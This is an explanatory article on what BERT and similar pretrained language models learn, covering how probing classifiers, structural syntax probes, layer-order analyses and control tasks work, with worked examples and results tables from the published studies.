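# What pretrained language models have learned: probing, behavioural tests and the biological approach

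## What is BERT, and why does anyone have to find out what it knows?

BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, is a language model that four researchers at Google published in October 2018. It is the best-known early example of a pretrained language model, a neural network that researchers first train to predict words in a large body of text and then adapt to a particular task, such as answering questions about a passage. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported record results on eleven language tasks. On GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests, the larger version of BERT scored 80.5, against 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model.

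BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words of English from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Nobody labelled the nouns, marked the subjects of the verbs or listed facts for it to remember. Yet it fills gaps in sentences with words that usually fit the grammar and are sometimes factually correct. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out what it learned and in what form.

### One sentence through the model

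*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". The example is useful because covering "goes" leaves a gap just after a plural noun, "keys", although the verb's subject, "boy", is singular.

BERT's tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole. A rarer word such as "flightless" becomes two pieces, "flight" and "less". A special mask token fills the gap, and the tokeniser adds one marker at the start and another at the end. Counting the full stop, the example has 13 tokens.

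Each token then gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version of the model. This starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second stretch of text (BERT can take two at a time). It does not yet contain any information about the neighbouring words. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) point out in *exBERT* that the vector in the gap carries no information about the missing word, so whatever the model works out about that word has to come from the rest of the sentence.

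It arrives there through 12 layers, each of which rewrites all 13 vectors. The part of a layer that lets one token affect another is called attention. An attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers apiece. The head then compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

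weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / 8) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / 8)

The head's output for token *i* is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. If the query at the gap matches the key of "boy", information from "boy" flows into the gap. Each layer runs twelve heads in parallel. A small network then processes their combined result one token at a time, and the layer adds its results to the vectors it received. Devlin and colleagues took this design, the Transformer, almost unchanged from work published in 2017.

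The vectors that come out of a layer are the model's representations, and unlike the starting vectors, they depend on context. Devlin illustrates this with the word "bank" in a slide talk on the model. Older methods gave the word one fixed vector, whereas a contextual model gives it different vectors in "open a bank account" and "on the river bank". For the 13-token example, every layer produces 9,984 unlabelled numbers.

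An output layer then takes the final vector at the gap and assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. If "goes" gets a higher probability than "go", the model has the right form of the verb.

### Masked prediction and fine-tuning

The training task is the same gap-filling exercise, called masked prediction. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy", it picks "hairy". It replaces the chosen word with the mask token 80% of the time and with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. The model assigns some probability *p* to the original word, and the training algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to make −log *p* smaller.

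The mask token never appears when people later use the model, so training with masks alone would leave a mismatch between training and use. The mixture also means that the model can't tell which visible words are genuine, so it has to keep a context-dependent representation of every token. This helps anyone who wants to study the vectors of ordinary nouns.

In a second training task, BERT received two stretches of text and had to classify the second as the real continuation of the first or as a random passage. The final model did this correctly 97 to 98% of the time. Training the base version, which has 110 million weights, took a million steps and four days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The large version has 24 layers and 340 million weights.

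After pretraining, a user fine-tunes the model by adding one output layer for the task and training the whole network a little further on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues report that this takes an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, a unit of those chips. Even on a paraphrase-recognition task with only 3,600 training examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% with a three-layer pretrained model to 87.8% with a 24-layer one. It seems unlikely that 3,600 examples taught a network of that size what a paraphrase is, so it probably had much of what it needed already. That inference is not certain, however. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of BERT research, cites experiments in which a BERT fine-tuned without any pretraining did as well on some tasks as a pretrained one whose weights stayed frozen.

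### What the training task leaves open

Knowing that a model was trained to predict missing words doesn't tell us how it predicts them, because training rewards any internal procedure that makes the right word more probable. To fill the gap after "keys", a network could work out which noun is the subject and match the verb to its number. It could also match the verb to the nearest noun, which is wrong here but right in most English sentences. Following this second rule would still improve the network's training score a good deal. Such a rule is a heuristic, a shortcut that gives the right answer on most items without the ability in question.

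The weights are public, but that doesn't help much either. As Trott (2023) points out in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, anyone can run "I like my coffee with cream and ____" through the network, read every number at every layer, and see whether the model gives "sugar" a higher probability than "salt". But the result covers only that sentence and doesn't provide a general principle for how the model treats a whole class of sentences, which is what people usually mean by an explanation.

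In the original BERT paper, Devlin and colleagues removed parts of the training procedure one by one and measured how far the scores dropped. These experiments show which parts matter for performance, but not whether the network contains anything like a subject or a plural. A year later, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) still described the mechanisms behind BERT's performance as unclear.

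### Decodable, used, and "behaves as if"

When a paper reports that BERT "knows" whether a noun is singular or plural, it may be making any of three claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, which researchers usually show by probing. They collect the vectors that BERT computes for thousands of nouns, label each noun as singular or plural, and train a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. BERT stays fixed. Most often the probe is linear, which means it only takes a weighted sum of the vector's 768 numbers and checks which side of a threshold the result falls on. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the property is decodable from the vectors. Lasri and colleagues found that a linear probe removes almost all uncertainty about whether a noun is singular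 or plural at every layer of BERT. When the verb is masked, its starting vector gives the probe no information about the verb's number, as one would expect of a blank, but later vectors give it more, and by the middle layers the probe can predict the missing verb's number almost perfectly.

None of this shows whether BERT uses the information. To show that it does, researchers have to intervene, which means changing the model's internal state on purpose and watching the output. Lasri and colleagues found the directions along which linear probes could separate singular from plural, erased them from the noun's vector at one layer, and let the rest of the network run. Doing this at any point from the starting vectors up to layer 6 lowered BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb form by 22 to 32 percentage points. At layer 8 the drop was 4 points, and from layer 9 onwards there was none. Erasing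 the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by 6 points in the starting vectors and not at all after that, so the larger drops were not simply due to deleting too much.

At layer 10, a probe can still easily detect the noun's number, but removing that information from the noun's position makes no difference to the verb. By then the information has apparently moved to other positions, and this task no longer uses the copy at the noun, though another task might. A probing study of layer 10 alone would correctly report that the noun's representation encodes number, but it could easily mislead readers into thinking the model still uses that copy to choose the verb. Lasri and colleagues also found evidence of the information arriving at the verb's position. Erasing number there barely reduced performance when done in the lower and middle layers, but reduced it by 23 to 33 points when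 done in the top three.

The remaining claim, that BERT behaves as if it knew the noun's number, calls for a behavioural test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The tester writes or collects sentences in which the right answer depends on the property, and compares the probabilities the model assigns. These are often minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "goes" or "go", and the model should assign the correct one a higher probability. Putting "keys" between "boy" and the verb tests whether the model simply makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. BERT does well on such tests, and according to the studies that Rogers and colleagues review, it does so even when the sentences are meaningless or a distracting clause separates subject and verb. Because the test involves no second model, the score reflects BERT's own ability, but it doesn't show how the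 network produces its answers.

Correct answers alone do not show which information a model used. In "these boys", the word "these" is also plural, so a network could pick the right verb while ignoring the noun. Lasri and colleagues tested this in BERT by blocking every other token from attending to the noun. Accuracy fell by up to about 40 points, so BERT does seem to rely mainly on the noun to tell whether the subject is singular or plural.

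Some of these claims imply others. A model cannot use information that is absent from its representations, so some probe, though not necessarily a linear one, must be able to decode whatever the model uses. But a probe may also decode information that the model does not use, and much of the field's history consists of researchers discovering how often they had assumed otherwise.

### How the study of BERT got a name

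BERT came out a few months after a model called ELMo, and both share their names with characters from the children's programme *Sesame Street*. Other groups continued the joke with names such as ERNIE, Grover and Big BIRD, as *Inside AI's Muppet Empire* recounts. The study of what goes on inside BERT has a similarly playful name, "BERTology". Trott calls the term somewhat tongue-in-cheek, and Hugging Face, the company behind a popular open-source library of language models, has a documentation page titled "BERTology" about a growing field that "some" call by that name. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) jokingly describes the models as newly evolved species, an analogy that others have since used more seriously.

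The survey by Rogers and colleagues, the first review of the field, established the word "BERTology" in the academic literature. *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, published in The Gradient, reports that the survey's first version, in February 2020, covered about 40 papers. By June there were over a hundred. The published version covers about 150, and the journal's page limit prevented it from including more.

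Rogers and colleagues explain the rush of studies partly by the design of the model. Transformers owe little to any theory of how people process language, so there was no ready explanation of why they should work. They are also expensive to train, which makes it hard to build many variants and compare them, so researchers studied trained models instead. Rogers and colleagues concluded that, after 150 studies, the field still had "more questions than answers" about how BERT works. They also complained that most researchers had investigated what information the model contains, and far fewer had tried to establish which information it uses.

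### BERT and today's generative models

The systems behind today's chatbots descend from the same Transformer design, but they differ from BERT in ways that affect what we can learn from studying it.

Generative models predict each token from the ones before it, so their vector for "boy" cannot depend on a verb that comes later. BERT uses the words on both sides, which was its selling point in 2018. When Devlin and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models on the same data, the two-sided one scored 87.9 on a question-answering test and the left-to-right one scored 77.8. But BERT is poorly suited to writing, because it is trained to fill gaps using the words after them as well as those before. It also learns from predictions for only 15% of the tokens it reads, while a left-to-right model learns from a prediction for almost every token.

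Language models have also grown since BERT. OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion weights, roughly 1,600 times as many as BERT's base version. Developers of the leading commercial models now seldom publish how many weights their models have.

Generative models also go through further training after pretraining. OpenAI used examples written by people and people's rankings of the model's answers to train InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3, to follow instructions, and chatbots since then have had some similar training. Their answers therefore reflect both what they learned from text and what later training rewarded. Before fine-tuning, BERT has learned only from raw text, which makes it better suited to studying what raw text can teach a model.

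That is one reason researchers still work with BERT in 2026. The others are mostly practical. Probing and interventions need access to a model's internal vectors, which companies rarely grant for their best systems, whereas anyone can download BERT and run it on modest hardware. Hugging Face still documents and supports it in version 5.12.0 of its library, current in mid-2026. BERT is also especially useful for testing new methods, because researchers can compare their results with those of the hundreds of groups that have already examined it.

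Trott takes seriously the worry that knowledge about one model goes out of date with the next. It is a fairly strong worry here, because the layer-by-layer figures for singular and plural nouns come from one trained network, the lower-case English base version, on one task. A left-to-right model also has to get the information that "boy" is singular to the verb, but these figures don't show that it does so in the same way.

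## How does a probe read information out of a model?

Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2022) formally sets out the procedure for training a probe on a model's vectors, largely to show how many choices it involves.

Call the original model *f*. It maps an input *x* to an output *ŷ*. For BERT, *x* is a stretch of text with some tokens masked, and *ŷ* is the model's prediction of those tokens. The model learned from an original dataset, *D*ₒ, which here means Wikipedia and the book collection. At layer *l* it computes the representations *f*ₗ(*x*). The probe *g* takes these and returns *ẑ*, a guess at a property *z* such as "noun" or "plural". Researchers train and test the probe on a probing dataset, *D*ₚ, which pairs inputs with the correct values of *z*. What comes out is a score, usually an accuracy:

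PERF(*g*, *f*, *D*ₒ, *D*ₚ)

This number depends on all four ingredients, not only on *f*. A more powerful probe may raise it, and so may an easier probing dataset. Two models have usually learned from different texts, so a gap between their scores may come from the texts rather than from how the models are built. In information-theoretic terms, the probe estimates how much seeing the vector reduces uncertainty about *z*, and a weak probe will underestimate the reduction.

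A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's hypothetical example, means little without comparisons. For a lower reference point, researchers use the score from always guessing the most common label, or from running the same probe on simpler word vectors or on a network with random weights. Probes on random networks do better than one might expect, because they can decode a good deal even from random features. The upper reference point may be human performance or a system built specially for the task. A probe can also memorise its answers, so researchers check for this with control tasks that have randomly assigned labels.

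Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on older, context-free word vectors. The next year, Xing Shi and colleagues applied it to a neural translation system with no built-in grammar to see how much syntax it had learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this work flourished from 2016 to 2019.

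### A part-of-speech probe, step by step

To test whether BERT's vectors distinguish nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, a researcher needs sentences with every word already labelled. She can get these from a treebank, a collection of text with grammatical annotations, such as the English Web Treebank.

She then freezes BERT's weights. Otherwise, training would change its vectors to suit the task, and the result would no longer show what BERT had learned from pretraining alone. For each token in a sentence, the frozen base model produces a starting vector and one vector from each of its 12 layers, 13 in total. The treebank labels whole words, but BERT may split a word into pieces, so she also has to decide whether to average the pieces' vectors or keep only the first.

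The probe itself is tiny. With a set of 17 tags, a linear probe on one layer has 768 weights and one constant per tag, or 13,073 numbers in all, against BERT's 110 million. For a word with vector *h*, it computes

P(tag *k*) = exp(*w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ) / Σₘ exp(*w*ₘ · *h* + *b*ₘ)

and training adjusts the *w*s and *b*s to make −log P smaller for the correct tag. The researcher trains on one part of the treebank, uses another part to choose settings such as the learning rate, and takes the score from sentences that played no role in either.

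She repeats this for every layer and compares the scores. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", "holds" is a verb, but in "the ship's holds" it is a noun. A probe on the starting vectors, which carry no context, has almost nothing to tell the two uses apart. If later layers have added information from the neighbouring words, a probe on one of those layers can get both right.

The starting vectors also provide the most important baseline. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that a probe on these vectors already labelled 89% of part-of-speech tags correctly, presumably because most words nearly always have the same tag. If a probe on layer 6 scored 95%, the six layers of context would account for 6 percentage points of that score.

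A low score is harder to interpret. If a linear probe does worse on layer 3 than on layer 6, the information may not be present yet at layer 3, or it may be in a form that the probe can't read. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the probe described next, points out that any probe tests only whether a model encodes something in a way that the probe can extract, which doesn't directly show whether the model has learned it.

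### Looking for a whole parse tree

A part-of-speech tag belongs to a single word, but much of grammar consists of relations between words. Linguists often draw these relations as a dependency tree, in which every word except the root is attached to another word, called its head. For example, an article is attached to its noun, and a subject to its verb. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The blog post gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Chef" is one link away from "was", while "store", which is right next to "was" in the sentence, is four links away. So the sentence means that the chef was out of food, even though it contains the words "the store was out of food".

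Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between a model's vectors match distances in the tree. Nobody would expect the raw distances to match, because the vectors have to carry a great deal besides grammar. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix *B*, which can rotate, stretch and discard directions in the vector space, and measures the squared distance afterwards:

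*d*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)² = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

To fit *B*, training compares this value with the tree distance *d*_T for every pair of words in every sentence *s* of a treebank, and minimises

Σₛ (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢⱼ | *d*_T(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

where |*s*| is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by its square stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. A single *B* has to serve all sentences.

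In "The old boy laughs", "the" and "old" depend on "boy", and "boy" depends on "laughs". The other three words are therefore each one link from "boy" and two links from each other. The following values are invented to illustrate what a partly trained probe might give.

| Pair | Tree distance | Probe's squared distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, boy | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| old, boy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
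| boy, laughs | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| The, old | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| The, laughs | 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| old, laughs | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The errors add up to 1.2. The formula counts each pair in both orders, which makes 2.4, and dividing by 4² gives a loss of 0.15. We can then build a tree by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the word with the shortest link to one already in the tree. From "The", the shortest link leads to "boy", and then "old" and "laughs" are added in turn, each linked to "boy". All three links are correct even though none of the distances is exact. Linking each word to the next would have got two links right but wrongly joined "The" to "old".

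Squaring the distances makes a perfect fit possible here. If "boy" is at the origin and the other three words are one unit out along three perpendicular axes, then by Pythagoras' theorem each is at squared distance 1 from "boy" and 2 from each of the others. Ordinary distances can't fit perfectly, because two words that are each 1 away from "boy" and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three words can't all be opposite one another. The same construction works for any tree if every link gets its own perpendicular direction. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice but left the reason open. This geometry is probably part of the reason.

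A second probe gives the direction of each link, which distances alone don't determine. It fits ‖*Bh*ᵢ‖² to a word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. When two words are linked, the deeper one depends on the other.

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and its predecessor ELMo on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. Their baselines contain information that would help a parser but should not be enough to parse a sentence. The rank correlation below compares the probe's distances with the true ones.

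| What the tree comes from | Links correct (%) | Rank correlation | Root correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to its neighbour | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| The same, passed through an untrained network layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
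| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

BERT large's 82.5% is best compared with the untrained layer's 59.8%. That layer has learned nothing about English, yet the probe gets most links right from it, mainly with trees that differ only slightly from a chain linking each word to the next. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 23 points, still a large gain for a probe this restricted. Letting *B* keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further improvement, although BERT large's vectors have 1,024.

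If BERT's vectors do reflect tree distance, that could help explain how it makes verbs agree with distant subjects, since a subject is always one link from its verb however many nouns stand between them. The blog post shows four sentences with more and more plural nouns inserted after a singular subject. The probe keeps the subject and verb close together throughout, although some of its other links are ones no parser would make, such as "the" attached to a verb. The verb's singular form might have helped BERT identify the subject, but a sentence with a wrongly plural verb produced much the same distances. The post presents the four sentences as an illustration, and they are too few to establish a general pattern.

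### Testing the probe on nonsense

The treebank sentences also make sense, so a probe could use their meaning to work out which words belong together. In a sentence about a boy, an apple and eating, this is easy to guess without any grammar. Linguists have long separated grammar from meaning. Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, and a reader of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" can tell that "slithy" describes the "toves" without knowing what either word means.

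In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) built a test from this idea. They took invented but pronounceable English words from a psychological database and added endings such as plurals by rule, which gave them 1,361 word types. In the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical type wherever they had one. They kept words such as "the" and "of", and the correct tree for each sentence stayed the same. They trained the probes on about 9,400 ordinary sentences and tested them on both the original and altered versions of about 1,400 test sentences. A probe that relied only on grammar should do equally well on both.

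All of them did worse on the nonsense sentences. Besides the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used a probe that learns distances that yield the right tree but don't have to match the exact number of links between words. With this probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 (a left-to-right model from OpenAI) and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline of context-free word vectors.

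The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a rule that ignores the words and returns the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's distance correlation was 0.078 higher than the rule's on ordinary sentences, but only 0.037 higher on nonsense. RoBERTa's lead shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 that comes from linking neighbouring words.

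So a good part of what the structural probe seemed to find in BERT came from word meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that BERT itself lacks the grammar. The probe learned from ordinary sentences and may have come to rely on meaning because it was available there. They would have liked to train it on nonsense too, but didn't have enough invented words. Some of the drop may also reflect damaged input, because BERT's tokeniser usually cuts an invented word into pieces and the probes received only the first piece's vector.

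They also object that the task is too easy to support large claims. If links have no direction or label, a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees (*n*ⁿ⁻² for *n* words), and a probe can score well by learning which shapes are most common in English. Adding directions and the 36 types of link in their treebank's scheme raises the number of possible trees to just over a billion. They conclude that results from these probes shouldn't be cited as evidence about syntax at all. That seems too strong, because neither word meaning nor typical tree shapes is a good explanation for the 20-point lead that BERT kept on nonsense. But it is a fair response to papers that cited the original scores as proof that BERT knows syntax.

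### Do the layers follow an order?

Before neural networks became standard, language software often worked in stages. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones classified names as people, places or organisations, identified semantic roles (who did what to whom), and resolved coreference (for example, which person "he" refers to). Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers contain the same stages in the same order.

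They used eight tasks from an earlier probing study, *What do you learn from context?* (2019), which had found that pretrained models represent syntax well but improve only slightly on context-free vectors when the task concerns meaning. The probe sees only the vectors of one or two phrases, not the rest of the sentence, and has to label them, for instance as a verb and the thing it acts on. Anything it gets right about how the phrases relate must therefore already be in their vectors.

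Instead of probing each layer separately, Tenney and colleagues let the probe mix them. For each task it receives

*h*ᵢ = γ Σₗ *s*ₗ *h*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where the weights *s*ₗ are positive, add up to 1 and are learned together with the probe. A large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. The average layer number under these weights, Σₗ *l* · *s*ₗ, is the task's "centre of gravity".

Their other measure estimates how many layers a correct answer needs. They train one probe on the starting vectors alone, another that can also use layer 1, another that can use layers 1 and 2, and so on. The gain Δₗ is the improvement in score when layer *l* becomes available, and the "expected layer" is Σₗ *l*Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ. If layers 1, 2 and 3 add 6, 3 and 1 points, the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 3) / 10 = 1.5.

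Tenney and colleagues found the traditional order in BERT large, with parts of speech first, then phrase structure and dependencies, then semantic roles, and finally coreference. The smaller BERT, which has 12 layers, showed roughly the same order. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over most of the network. On two of the semantic tasks, the mixing weights were close to uniform. The two measures also differed on depth, with the largest gains mostly in layers 1 to 7 and the largest weights mostly in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed this difference to easy examples, which a probe can guess from shallow cues many layers before it can resolve the hard ones.

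Individual sentences did not always follow the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the lowest layers label "toronto" as a place. A poster by Tenney and colleagues shows that by layers 2 to 3 the probes label it as the thing being "smoked", and that over layers 3 to 7 they switch its label from place to organisation, meaning the sports team. Here information about semantic roles seems to have come first and corrected the simpler decision about what kind of entity "toronto" is. Strictly speaking, the probes' labels change, although Tenney and colleagues describe this as the model revising its beliefs.

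The finding spread quickly. Belinkov reports that evidence of local processing in lower layers and global processing in higher ones led engineers to build a question-answering system whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) found much weaker support for a pipeline in BERT than people had assumed. They first reanalysed a related study by Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues, the source of the often-repeated summary that BERT's lower layers hold surface information, its middle layers syntax and its upper layers meaning. Across the study's ten tasks, the type of task and its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.596. Without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, the correlation fell to 0.269. Four of the five semantic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, as the syntactic tasks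 did. The differences between layers can also be tiny. Layers 6 and 11, for example, were 0.3 points apart in detecting a sentence's tense.

In Tenney and colleagues' own results, the expected layer correlates strongly with the traditional order (*r* = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlates only weakly (*r* = 0.319, *p* = 0.44). With only eight tasks, the weak correlation can't rule the order out, but it doesn't support it much either.

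Niu and colleagues argue that the expected layer is misleading as well. If each of 24 layers adds the same small amount to a task's score, the expected layer is 12.5, although nothing in particular happens at layer 12 or 13. A task with most of its gain in layer 1 would get a much lower value. The expected layer can therefore rise simply because a task's gains are spread out, and Tenney and colleagues reported that the gains on semantic tasks were spread out. The largest single gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six. Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because the numbers give only an order and the step from layer 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 20 to 21. They conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information all being present throughout the layers, with the semantic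 information spread more evenly.

Their own probe, GridLoc, learns weights for positions in the sentence as well as for layers, and can vary these weights from sentence to sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds per task. Surface tasks were again separate from the others, in the lower layers, while the rank correlation for syntactic and semantic tasks alone was 0.134 in the run they display. How much the most heavily weighted layer varied across sentences also depended on the seed. On the task of spotting two swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another. Both runs used the same BERT model, so the difference came from the probe.

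A modest version of the original claim still holds. Surface properties are easiest to read from the lower layers, and the more semantic tasks keep improving as layers are added. The evidence from these probes is not enough to conclude that the model processes syntax and meaning in separate, successive stages. Other researchers have since re-tested the order by removing information from the vectors instead of reading it.

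### Syntax probes in generative models

Neither dispute ended with BERT. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses structural probes and an expected-layer measure to follow how a syntactic structure builds up from layer to layer, so both criticisms apply to it. The probes may pick up meaning as well as grammar, and the average over layer numbers may reflect how widely information is spread.

Left-to-right models raise a further difficulty for the structural probe. In "The old boy laughs", GPT-2's vector for "The" cannot reflect which noun the article belongs to, because the noun comes later. The probe needs the positions of all the words to fit together into one tree, and only BERT can adjust each position to the whole sentence. This may be part of why GPT-2 did worst on the nonsense sentences, though Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not test that explanation.

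*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as still unclear whether structural probes detect abstract syntax in such models or follow other cues. It examines how three factors influence the probe's predictions: linear distance (the number of words between two linked words), the depth of the link in the tree, and surprisal (how unexpected a word is, given the model's predictions). Linear distance is an obvious candidate because linking neighbouring words was enough to get 48.9% of links right in Hewitt and Manning's test. The study also compares the probes with human behaviour and aims to provide a benchmark for them, which the original tests on ordinary newspaper text did not offer.

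As Belinkov points out, all these probes require researchers to decide in advance what to look for and to have data labelled for it. Such data exists mostly for English and for a fairly short list of properties. Much recent work on generative models instead uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rebuild a model's vectors from a small number of active features. Researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to. According to Barez and colleagues, these methods had been applied to models with billions of weights by mid-2024. However, testing whether a feature tracks the subject of a sentence still requires sentences in which the subject is marked.

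## Does a high probe score describe the model or the probe?

A probe is a trained model too, so it can learn things on its own. Suppose a part-of-speech probe labels 97% of words correctly. BERT's vectors may separate nouns from verbs so clearly that the probe only has to read off the difference. But the vectors may also only identify each word, while the probe has learned from its training data that "boy" is a noun and "the" an article. In that case the score reflects the probe and its training data more than BERT.

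### Scores from untrained networks

One check is to run the same probe on a network that has learned nothing. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, did this with the small version of GPT-2. They made a copy with the same architecture but random weights, then trained a two-layer probe on the vectors from each network. The table gives the percentage of labels each probe predicted correctly.

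| Task | Always guessing the most common label | Random GPT-2 | Pretrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.6 | 47.9 | 94.0 |
| Type of phrase | 35.7 | 45.2 | 82.1 |
| Type of named entity | 15.9 | 35.9 | 88.4 |
| Semantic role | 33.4 | 53.1 | 84.1 |
| Coreference | 78.3 | 78.3 | 87.1 |

The random network has not learned any English, yet on four of the five tasks a probe on it does clearly better than always guessing the most common label. This is probably because the network still gives each token its own starting vector. Random weights scramble these vectors but leave them distinct, so the probe can recognise many words and learn their usual labels.

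Scores rise much further if the network keeps its trained word vectors and only the layers above them are random. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such a network from ELMo. A linear probe on it got 96.3% of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 96.6% on the second layer of the trained ELMo. From accuracy alone, one could conclude that training had taught the second layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

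### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. For this they invented the control task, which uses the same sentences and the same set of labels as the real task but gives every word in the vocabulary a random label. The word keeps that label wherever it occurs. With a vocabulary of five words, the labels might look like this:

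| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | article | verb |
| boy | noun | noun |
| old | adjective | article |
| keys | noun | verb |
| holds | verb or noun, depending on the sentence | adjective |

The control labels for "the boy holds the old keys" are then verb, noun, adjective, verb, article, verb. Nothing in English connects "old" with the label "article", so a model can't have learned these pairings in pretraining. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its label during training. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If it gets 95% of the real labels and 70% of the control labels right, its selectivity is 25 percentage points.

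Hewitt and Liang used the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank and drew the control labels so that each tag appeared about as often as in the real data. They tested the probes on the first layer of ELMo, not on BERT. In the table below, a hidden layer is a set of units between the vector and the output that lets a probe combine the vector's numbers nonlinearly.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
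|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real task. The larger ones can also learn over 92% of the random labels, so their extra 0.1 point may come from memorising more easily. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way of restraining probes, made little difference. With 40% of units switched off, the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

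Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. That probe is still less selective than the linear probe, even though it has about 11,000 weights and the linear probe has about 46,000. So counting weights is not a reliable way to tell how much a probe can memorise.

Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and researchers had previously taken such gaps to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes are more accurate on the first layer because it makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to. Selectivity was only 20.6 on the network with random layers, so the probe probably relied more on recognising words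 there than it did on the trained second layer, although the accuracies were nearly equal.

Accuracy and selectivity conflict on the harder task of finding each word's head in the dependency tree. The control version randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real heads and 93.0% of the control heads, so its selectivity was −0.7. A simpler probe, linear in each word's vector, had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real heads. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler probe may be unable to extract some information about trees, in which case the less selective probe might be the better choice.

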